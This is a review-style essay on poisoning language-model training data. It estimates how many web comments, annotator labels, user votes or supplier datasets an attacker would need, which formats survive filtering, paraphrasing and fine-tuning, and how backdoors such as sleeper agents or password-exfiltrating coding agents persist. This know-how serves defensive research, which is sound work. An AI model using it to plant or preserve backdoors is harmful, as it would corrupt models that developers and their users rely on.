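How quickly the damage shrinks depends on the exponent a. In a standard smooth model of training, a would be 2. The clean model is at a minimum of the error, where a small change in any direction barely raises it, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The exponents in the experiments were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues explain them with a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. In one setting of that model, a is 2/3 when parameters and data grow together and 3/2 when data is plentiful. Cutting the poisoned share to a thousandth would then reduce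 the damage 100-fold in the first case and more than 30,000-fold in the second. The simplified model is a form of linear regression, so these numbers show only how much the ratio of data to parameters could matter. In either case, a few hundred documents in trillions of tokens would not noticeably lower a model's general quality.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would keep model size fixed and vary only the amount of clean data, over a much wider range than fourfold. It need not be very expensive. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about three times as much computation as the largest run by Souly and colleagues. Comparing that model with one of the same size trained on 20 billion tokens would cover a 500-fold range.

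Each training run could include several backdoors, each with its own trigger and a different number of poisoned documents (100, 250, 1,000, 10,000 and more), so that researchers could estimate the threshold from one model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned five separate backdoors into a single model, but the triggers might interfere with one another in pretraining. The researchers would need several runs at each dataset size, because the agent results varied so much. They would also need to include a backdoor that runs commands and a preference that has no trigger, and to test every model before and after its later training.

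The gibberish backdoor should still need only about 250 poisoned documents at 10 trillion training tokens if success depends on their number, but about 125,000 if it depends on their share of the training data. A result in between would show how strongly clean data dilutes the poison. Testing this at frontier scale would require a developer willing to plant a harmless backdoor in a full-scale training run.

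## Does planted text reach the model and survive training?

In the experiments that count poisoned documents, researchers put the documents straight into the training data, but an outsider's text first has to get past the developer's filters. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how much of an outsider's text would get through, using text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites.

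### From a comment box to the training set

Comments let attackers add text to pages they do not own, and they are available on a far wider range of sites than Wikipedia edits. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for the code of known comment systems. In saved copies of the pages that had comments, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers they had written to praise one brand over a rival. They then extracted each page's text and applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, the open training dataset for Olmo 3.

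The chance that a sampled page would carry the planted text into the training set is the product of three shares:

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed every filter. Multiplying these percentages gives about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to start with about 190,000 pages. The table follows those pages through each step. Its last column is calculated from the published percentages and is not a result that Graf and colleagues report.

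| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the crawl | – | about 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 pages take the attacker almost no effort, because a script can detect that they have no comment section and skip them. Most of the effort goes into posting about 6,300 comments.

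An attacker who chose pages carefully might need far fewer comments. The filters keep or remove whole pages, and many of the pages they removed would have failed even without the planted comment. Real comments did only a little better than planted ones, with 7.2% surviving the filters. Since the Dolma 3 filters are public, an attacker could run them on each page first and post only on pages that pass. If adding the comment never changed the result, text extraction would be the only remaining obstacle, and about 350 comments would be enough. Developers with different filters would keep different pages, so this works best against those who publish their methods.

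Rewording the comments helped less. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise its planted comments over several rounds and told it which earlier versions had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. The filters do not check facts, and one comment that passed them claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% includes all pages with a comment system, even those where a stranger can't post. In a larger scan in the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had forms that accept posts without an account. An attacker who used only these pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find room for the same 6,300 comments.

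The estimate also leaves out moderation. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming the sites and their users. They tested posting software only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allow anonymous comments. They did not measure how many comments a spam filter would block or a site owner would delete. The attacker would need 63,000 posts if one comment in ten stayed up until the crawler came, and 630,000 if one in a hundred did. The larger number would also give a spam filter that serves many sites more chances to detect the pattern.

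Timing is another uncertainty. The sample contains only pages Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a real attacker depends on a crawler returning to the page after they post. But a comment that stays up for years can enter several snapshots.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share, so the comparison shows how large the opening is but very little about what one attacker could achieve.

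Placing text on other people's pages doesn't guarantee that a crawl will capture it. Graf and colleagues tested online advertising as a second route because it gives strangers space on thousands of sites. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a visitor's browser fills when the page loads, and Common Crawl saves pages without running the code that fills them. When the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents never become part of the page's own text. The little text that did appear was automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

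### Why 6,300 comments would not plant the gibberish backdoor

This estimate and the 250-document result come from studies that used very different texts, so together they don't establish that 6,300 comments could plant a backdoor in a large model. Graf and colleagues encourage that conclusion by using 250 as a target in their own calculation.

The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. To match the total amount of poisoned text, an attacker would have to post about 210,000 comments so that about 8,400 survived. Fewer might be enough, because Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate training steps containing poison also matters. Nobody seems to have tested whether 250 ordinary pages with 50 poisoned tokens each would plant a backdoor. Longer comments would reduce the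 number needed, but a moderator would easily notice a thousand words of nonsense under a travel blog, and the nonsense might make the page fail a filter.

The inclusion estimate also applies only to fluent text about brands. Gibberish may be less likely to reach the model, particularly if the developer has a language model rewrite web pages before training, as DatologyAI did at very large scale for Arcee's Trinity model. To test this, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

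| Planted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The repeated wording | 1.0% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, then a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

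A model that paraphrases a page tends to remove anything that looks like an error, including random characters and meaningless trigger words. Planted claims look like ordinary content, so about two-thirds of them survived paraphrasing. Harmful answers usually survived too, but their triggers rarely did. Without the trigger, the text can't teach a model to misbehave only when the trigger appears.

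So rewriting defends well against crude backdoors but poorly against propaganda. It protects less if the developer also trains on the original pages. A trigger made of ordinary text might also survive better than a nonsense word. Hu and colleagues used file paths as triggers and placed them in believable technical documents, but their attack also depends on the model learning the exact command and web address. A paraphrase could alter either, and they did not test this.

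Fine-tuning removes much of the effect of propaganda. Graf and colleagues trained models on data with 0.1% of tokens poisoned and measured how much more often each one preferred the promoted brand than a clean model of the same size did. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour and measured again. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
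|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The remaining 2.6 points in the largest model may be noise, since the team tested only 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of brands. In these tests, the poison was formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant. When the text had no user and assistant labels, and so looked more like a normal comment, the difference in the largest model fell from 18.2 points to −0.3.

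Even this small effect took a lot of poison. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the 0.1% that was poisoned came to 52 million tokens, or roughly a million short comments. At the estimated survival rate, an attacker would need about 26 million posts to get that many into the training set. With a hundredth as much poison, the difference after fine-tuning was 2.3 points, and the attacker would need about 260,000 posts. Matching that smaller dose in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would take about 76 million posts if the effect depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, as seems likely for opinions.

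### Which behaviours outlast fine-tuning

Some planted behaviours survive training much better than brand preferences did in that experiment. Zhang, Rando and colleagues compared four planted behaviours in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each model then went through clean fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The team called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a fairly low bar.

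| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after all later training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
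| Favouring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack. The attack clearly persisted when they poisoned 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, but not when they poisoned 0.0001%. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 100 and 250 documents, or 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, which falls between these two amounts. The two results agree only roughly, because Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish before any later training.

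This study doesn't show whether less than 0.1% would have worked for the other three behaviours. Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1% is practical because an attacker could edit enough of Wikipedia just before a snapshot. By their figures, the attacker would need to get poisoned text into about 2.3% of Wikipedia. At the average success rate of 6.5% per edit, that would mean editing roughly a third of all articles within about a day, or fewer if the attacker picked those where edits last longest. The study's poisoned documents were easy to recognise because they imitated chats in the formats of five existing chatbots.

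The attack on safety training may have failed because that training includes many harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them, which is the opposite of what the poison taught. Nothing in the later training involved the gibberish trigger. The harmful-request trigger still often made the model's answers break down into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their briefly trained models were not capable enough to learn to give coherent harmful answers, in which case the attack might work on a more capable model.

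They also found that planted preferences persisted, while Graf and colleagues found that such preferences almost disappeared in their larger models. Both studies poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens but used different fine-tuning data and tests. It is therefore unclear how well planted preferences survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far on whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. They tested their command-running backdoor after each stage of training. The table shows the results for their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters and was pretrained on data that was 0.1% poisoned. As before, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

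| Stage just completed | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. Hu and colleagues explain that before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the chat format used in deployment, so it could not show what it had picked up in pretraining. On a single attempt, the finished model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string.

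These figures depend heavily on how the attacker writes the poison. One version of the documents imitated chats in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command, while the other stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix. With the file path, the attack succeeded on the finished model 3.2% of the time for the chats and 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean chats easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not correct something the model has learned as a fact. If they are right, Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated persistence by using only imitation chats. The prose is also harder to filter out because it has no chat markers.

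But the later training in this experiment was light. It used about 135,000 general and command-line examples, 15,000 safety examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. The Olmo 3 recipe uses over ten times as many example answers and preference pairs, preceded by a middle stage of training on selected high-quality text. Hu and colleagues left out that stage and say its effect on poison is unknown. Their 0.1% poisoning rate also amounts to about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured, placing that many through comments would require over 12 million posts, each several times longer than the comments in that test.

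### Backdoors that researchers trained in on purpose

Much of the other evidence comes from experiments that begin with a backdoor already in place. The best known is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave in response to a trigger, for instance by writing insecure code. The behaviour survived later safety training, particularly in larger models. However, the researchers inserted the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a real attacker could get access at that stage. The study is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor the model has learned well, but it did not test whether scattered web pages could plant one.

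*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each later training stage separately. In its scenario, a malicious supplier gives a developer a model with a backdoor that makes it upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when a certain comment appears in a program's code. The developer then fine-tunes the model on clean programming tasks and trains it further with reinforcement learning.

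| Model size (parameters) | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of only six cases out of 100. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a similar result for another backdoor in coding agents. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning restored the general performance the model had lost when the researchers implanted the backdoor, but left the attack's success rate essentially unchanged. Twelve steps is very little training, so this result adds only modest support.

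A developer might have noticed something wrong with the largest model Zhan and colleagues tested, because the backdoored version solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original. Further training did not repair this loss.

Zhan and colleagues also looked for reasons why some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Their analysis starts from the effect of a single training step on clean data, which is approximately

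B(after) ≈ B(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

Here B is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to misbehave after the trigger, η is the step size, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of B and of the loss on clean data. If the product of the gradients is negative, learning the clean task raises B and weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the clean task is mostly unrelated to the backdoor and leaves it in place.

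Using this, the team built an attack that strengthens the backdoor and makes it more compatible with clean training before the supplier releases the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate after all later training rose from 20% to 76%. The attack requires training the model directly, so someone who only plants text on the web cannot use it, but they can choose a behaviour that normal fine-tuning is unlikely to counteract.

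The formula also helps explain the earlier results. Safety training opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, so the product is negative, whereas a command tied to an unusual file path rarely appears in clean data. But the formula doesn't fully explain why, in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100,000 harmless examples nearly eliminated a backdoor in Llama although none contained the trigger. A slightly negative product could add up over thousands of steps, and a backdoor learned from a few fine-tuning examples may be more fragile than one learned from half a million documents in pretraining.

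### Following one attack from start to finish

No published study seems to have followed a single attack from a live web page to a finished model. Graf et al. came closest, but they simulated the posting and trained their models on fixed amounts of poison instead of on the pages that passed the filters. Hu et al. and Souly et al. started with the poison already in the training data.

Researchers could test these steps together in one experiment without harming anyone. They would invent a brand and a harmless backdoor, then post comments designed to plant both on websites whose owners had agreed to take part and kept their usual spam filters and moderators. They would count how many comments remained in the next few Common Crawl snapshots, run those pages through several curation pipelines, including one that rewrites text, and pretrain a model on the output. They would then put the model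 through a full post-training recipe such as Olmo 3's, testing it after every stage.

The first attempt might well have no detectable effect on the finished model. If so, the researchers could add more copies of the surviving pages until an effect appeared, then use the number of copies to estimate how many posts an attacker would need. They should do this separately for the brand and the backdoor, because rewriting and fine-tuning affect the two so differently.

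An open experiment of this kind would still not test the largest developers' private crawlers and filters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive. A developer that posted the text on the public web instead of inserting it into the dataset could also measure how much of the text its crawler collects and how much its filters keep.

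## Is fine-tuning data easier to reach?

Poisoning fine-tuning data seems to let an attacker avoid the filters and later training that stop most poisoned web text. Fine-tuning datasets are small and show the model directly how to answer. In Souly and colleagues' tests, a few dozen poisoned examples could be enough for an attack to succeed, almost regardless of the dataset's size.

Fine-tuning data is hard for attackers to reach because few people can add examples to the data used to fine-tune a commercial chatbot. Those with access include contributors to public datasets, paid annotators, users who rate answers, and companies that sell training data or whole models.

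Customers who fine-tune a model for themselves have the easiest access to fine-tuning data. Results for attacks by these customers often appear alongside results for other poisoning attacks, but a customer who corrupts their own copy of a model doesn't affect the model everyone else uses.

### Customers who corrupt their own copy

Some developers let customers upload examples and receive a private, fine-tuned version of a model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's service with four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. All four models became more willing to answer harmful requests. OpenAI's checks caught and disabled the altered versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the researchers later got a version of GPT-4o past the checks. That version refused 4% of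 harmful test requests, while the original had refused 94%.

Other teams have removed models' safety training with little money, data or computing time. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one team spent less than $200, another used 100 malicious examples and about an hour on a graphics processor, and a third needed only ten examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The attack is easy because the customer has powers that an outsider lacks. They choose the whole dataset, so everything they plant is included unless the provider's moderation blocks it. They can train the model on it several times (Bowen and colleagues did so five times), and no safety training follows unless they want it. The result is a form of misuse, much like a jailbreak, and providers have good reason to prevent it. But to affect anyone else, the same ten examples would have to get into the provider's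 own training data, and their effect would have to last through everything the provider does next.

In one of their scenarios, Bowen and colleagues consider an attacker who posts harmful text on the web for developers to collect. They simulated this by fine-tuning models on datasets with at least 0.5% poisoned data, but they acknowledge that the real share could be orders of magnitude lower.

A company can also accidentally bias its own copy of a model. For example, a news business might fine-tune it on articles that lean to one side. GPT-4 and GPT-4o developed a strong political bias after fine-tuning on at most 100 slanted answers. An outsider who could influence the company's articles would reach its readers, but not other GPT-4o users.

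The paper's findings on model size apply more widely. Among 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones generally learned harmful answers and political bias faster from the same data. The trend was similar for a backdoor in program code, but not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 series, however, larger versions were less susceptible. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.5%, so these results are weak evidence about what a frontier model would learn from a much smaller share of poisoned data.

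### Public instruction datasets

Some instruction datasets accept contributions from anyone. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, an academic collection called Super-NaturalInstructions. They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on ten of its tasks, with about 500 examples each, and spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, over five of the tasks. They wanted the model to judge any text positive if it mentioned James Bond.

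The researchers then gave the models negative passages about Bond from 13 tasks that had not appeared in training. The model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of them. It still misjudged 55.6% when the poisoned examples had correct labels, which would leave a reviewer nothing wrong to find. The smallest model, with 770 million parameters, was less than half as vulnerable as the 3-billion-parameter model. But the largest model best resisted a different attack, meant to make models fail at every kind of task, so the study found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability.

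Filtering helped somewhat. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of examples that the model found hardest to predict, which included half of the poisoned examples. The error rate on Bond passages fell to 35.2%, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 3%. A developer would have to accept that loss without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the data.

T5 is now an old model, and the experiment placed the poison directly in the data. Later work uses less poison but mostly still places it there directly. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack that poisoned 0.1% of the training data and raised the rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests attacks with about 1% poison, such as ten question-and-answer pairs, that make a model insert the attacker's chosen content whenever it performs a certain task. It assumes that victims download unverified datasets from public sites such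 as Hugging Face.

That plausibly describes a student or a small company. A frontier developer can, at least in principle, write its own examples or inspect what it downloads. But even carefully assembled fine-tuning data may include text from strangers, as Olmo 3's does through WildChat. The chatbot's users wrote only the questions in WildChat, so an attacker would have much less control than Wan and colleagues assumed.

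### Paid annotators

Preference training depends on people who read two answers and choose the better one. In the classic version, the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who wanted a secret word that would make the finished model comply with any harmful request. The experiment used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer only 42.5% of the time when the word was present, down from 73.3%.

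The chat model was much harder to corrupt. In Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (some 2,100) were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attack covered a single topic or if the model went through reinforcement learning on the data twice. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% is likely impractical. They suspect that the training method tolerates false labels because it has to handle frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

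The experiment's set-up also made the attack easier because nobody checked the labels, the same annotator wrote each prompt and judged the answers, and the developer reused the prompts for reinforcement learning. These conditions matched the 2022 Anthropic procedure on which the experiment was based, but current practice may differ.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor.

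In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning at more than one stage of post-training, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The first stage had 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and the attacker replaced some of the refusals with harmful answers. The second stage used the same Anthropic comparisons as Rando and Tramèr. The table shows how often the trigger produced a harmful answer after both stages. Where the second stage was poisoned, the results are for the smallest model.

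| Refusals poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Method in second stage | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about 22) | None | DPO | Near zero |
| None | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% | DPO | Near 100% |
| 2% (90) | None | Reward model | Near zero |
| None | 5% | Reward model | No meaningful effect |
| 2% (90) | 5% | Reward model | High |

Ninety poisoned refusals gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% right after the first stage of training. Clean preference training in the second stage seemed to remove the backdoor, but Sanderson and colleagues argue that it only deactivates it, because a small amount of poisoned data in that stage brings it back. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were harmless.

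The fifth row casts doubt on the older result. Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned comparisons into the first stage, for simplicity, and reported that the attack did not depend on this. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the data in the second stage alone had almost no effect. The two studies used different models and settings, so their findings do not strictly contradict each other, but an annotator who only ranks answers may need to poison more than 5%.

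*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic kind of annotator is one who can choose the wrong answer but cannot change the text. If, for example, 100 people shared the 42,500 comparisons equally, each would label 425, or 1%. Two colluding annotators could reach the 2% that worked under DPO, provided they also controlled the prompts. An attack through a reward model would need at least five. A data supplier that sold both example answers and comparisons would need no accomplices.

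### Ratings from users

Ordinary users can influence training if the developer trains on their ratings of the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker with no other access, who could write prompts and vote answers up or down but could not write the answers. Such an attacker can reward a false statement only if the model produces it, and the paper found that a user could get the model to do so part of the time and then reward it.

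They tested this mainly on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary feedback.

| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | False answer rose from 5% to 51–65% |
| Belief in false financial news, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | False answer rose from 34% to 80.7% |
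| Insecure program code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% of answers insecure |
| False claims about the animal or the news, open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Model reverted to its earlier answers |
| False claims, open-ended, preliminary run | 5,000 of 10,000 | False claim in 16% of answers |

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the last three rows are more informative than the first two. Those rows suggest that it is far easier to use votes to make a model do more often what it already does sometimes, such as skipping a security check in code, than to teach it a new fact.

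Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of the multiple-choice questions. However, most of these experiments used a training method designed for single up or down votes. With DPO instead, the model chose the false answer about the invented animal only 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to their main results, but the effects look much weaker.

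The training experiments used no commercial systems. Hillel and colleagues assume that a developer trains on votes more or less as they arrive. A developer could hinder a lone attacker by counting only a few votes per account or ignoring ratings of unusual prompts, but the number of developers who do either is not public. Raw ratings are poor training data even without an attacker. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for a harmful answer that its safety training should have prevented.

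### Purchased training environments

Reinforcement learning often uses tasks that a program can score, such as maths problems with known answers. A task and the program that scores it make up a training environment. A company that sells environments decides what the model attempts and what earns a reward, so it has more control than an annotator does.

The closest experiment, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), poisoned the data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by changing only the prompts. About 200 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor that undid a model's safety training, regardless of the dataset's size. The attack hardly affected how well the model learned its tasks, so a developer watching the usual scores would have seen nothing unusual.

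The paper attributes the low number to how little models forget during reinforcement learning. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning left an existing backdoor almost untouched. But the paper's experiment assumed that the attacker's samples were already in the training set. It did not involve a real supplier, and nobody seems to have published an account of how the large laboratories inspect the environments they buy.

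### Models from other companies

A supplier of a complete model can use as much poisoned data as it likes and test the backdoor before release. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) prepared compromised models by poisoning a quarter or half of the data, and found that the backdoors persisted when a developer fine-tuned the models on clean data.

Nearly half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey fine-tuned somebody else's model. Well-known products are also built this way. Zhan and colleagues cite Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which starts from the open model Kimi K2.5. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but Cursor has to trust its supplier about everything done to the model before Cursor received it.

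Later training offers only partial protection, especially against an attacker who prepares for it. In the strongest attack by Zhan and colleagues, the attacker knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for but had no access to the developer's data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes a chatbot reveal a company's confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so an ordinary performance test would not have exposed the backdoor.

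Buyers have few reliable ways to check a model for backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on a scanner that examines a model's parameters. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that Hugging Face has introduced digital signatures for models, but that few people use them and that no standard integrity check works across platforms. A signature would only prove that nobody had altered the file since the supplier signed it.

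Downloading a model that a third party has already fine-tuned adds further risk. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the safety training or knowing fully how the supplier made them.

A frontier developer that pretrains its own models largely avoids this route. It would still be exposed if it used an outside model to write or rewrite training data, since a hidden preference in that model could affect the text.

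### Can vetting suppliers close these routes?

Hu and colleagues assume that developers keep fine-tuning data private and safe, and a sceptic could argue that this is generally true. A large developer can avoid unverified datasets, sign contracts with known suppliers, and ignore or limit user ratings. Anyone who sabotages the work risks being sued or fired, unlike an anonymous commenter on a blog.

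This works well against anonymous outsiders but less well against people inside the supply chain, because a contract with a labelling company doesn't mean that each of its workers has been vetted. The workers who sabotaged labels, as reported in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, had permission to handle the data.

Bad preference labels are also difficult to spot. Rando and Tramèr note that safety datasets are supposed to contain harmful requests, so a reviewer cannot find poisoned examples just by searching for such requests. Honest annotators often disagree, so an odd choice is weak evidence of poisoning. Having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers would make the attack harder, but Anthropic did not try this for its dataset because using a single annotator per prompt had given good results.

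That dataset dates from 2022, and a developer with today's budgets may check far more. But commercial developers describe their suppliers only in general terms, and nobody seems to have published how many deliberately bad examples a developer's checks catch. Organisations in general have difficulty vetting crowdsourced examples, which is a reason not to assume that the checks work.

Without such figures, the best guide is how much each person or company supplies. One annotator among thousands would struggle to supply even 1% of the comparisons. A firm that provides a tenth of them, and some of the example answers, would exceed every amount that worked in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Vetting would then depend on the firm's honesty and the security of its systems.

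## Would real attackers choose poisoning?

Attackers may ignore poisoning even when it is cheap and technically sound, because they have other ways to make a model misbehave. They will choose it only if it offers more than those methods for the same effort.

### The economics of attacking a model

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that attackers prefer simpler methods. Academics wrote it with security specialists from companies such as Meta and Norton. Hyrum Anderson also worked with Carlini on the expired-domain study, so a person can evidently hold both positions. The title refers to evasion, in which an attacker uses a model's gradients to calculate small changes to an input that will fool the finished model.

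Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found none. They then examined data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, fake sites built to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the team found tricks that scammers have used for decades.

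In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors with as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure what an attack requires by the number of attempts, which would miss the time these teams spent. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

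This evidence is about evasion, so it has little direct bearing on poisoning. Planting text on a web page requires no gradients either. The team reports a remark from industry, *Real attackers guess*, that would describe the 250-document attack fairly well. The economic argument does apply to poisoning, though. If attackers take the cheapest route to their goal, they will choose poisoning only when it is cheaper than their other options.

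Poisoners also get slow and incomplete feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that attackers often can't see how a company's system reacted to them, or even whether machine learning was involved. Someone who plants a web page has to wait until a crawler collects it and the developer trains and releases a model. If the trigger does nothing, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter removed it or later training erased the effect. A successful attack is easier to confirm, because anyone can type a trigger into a public chatbot.

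### Instructions instead of training data

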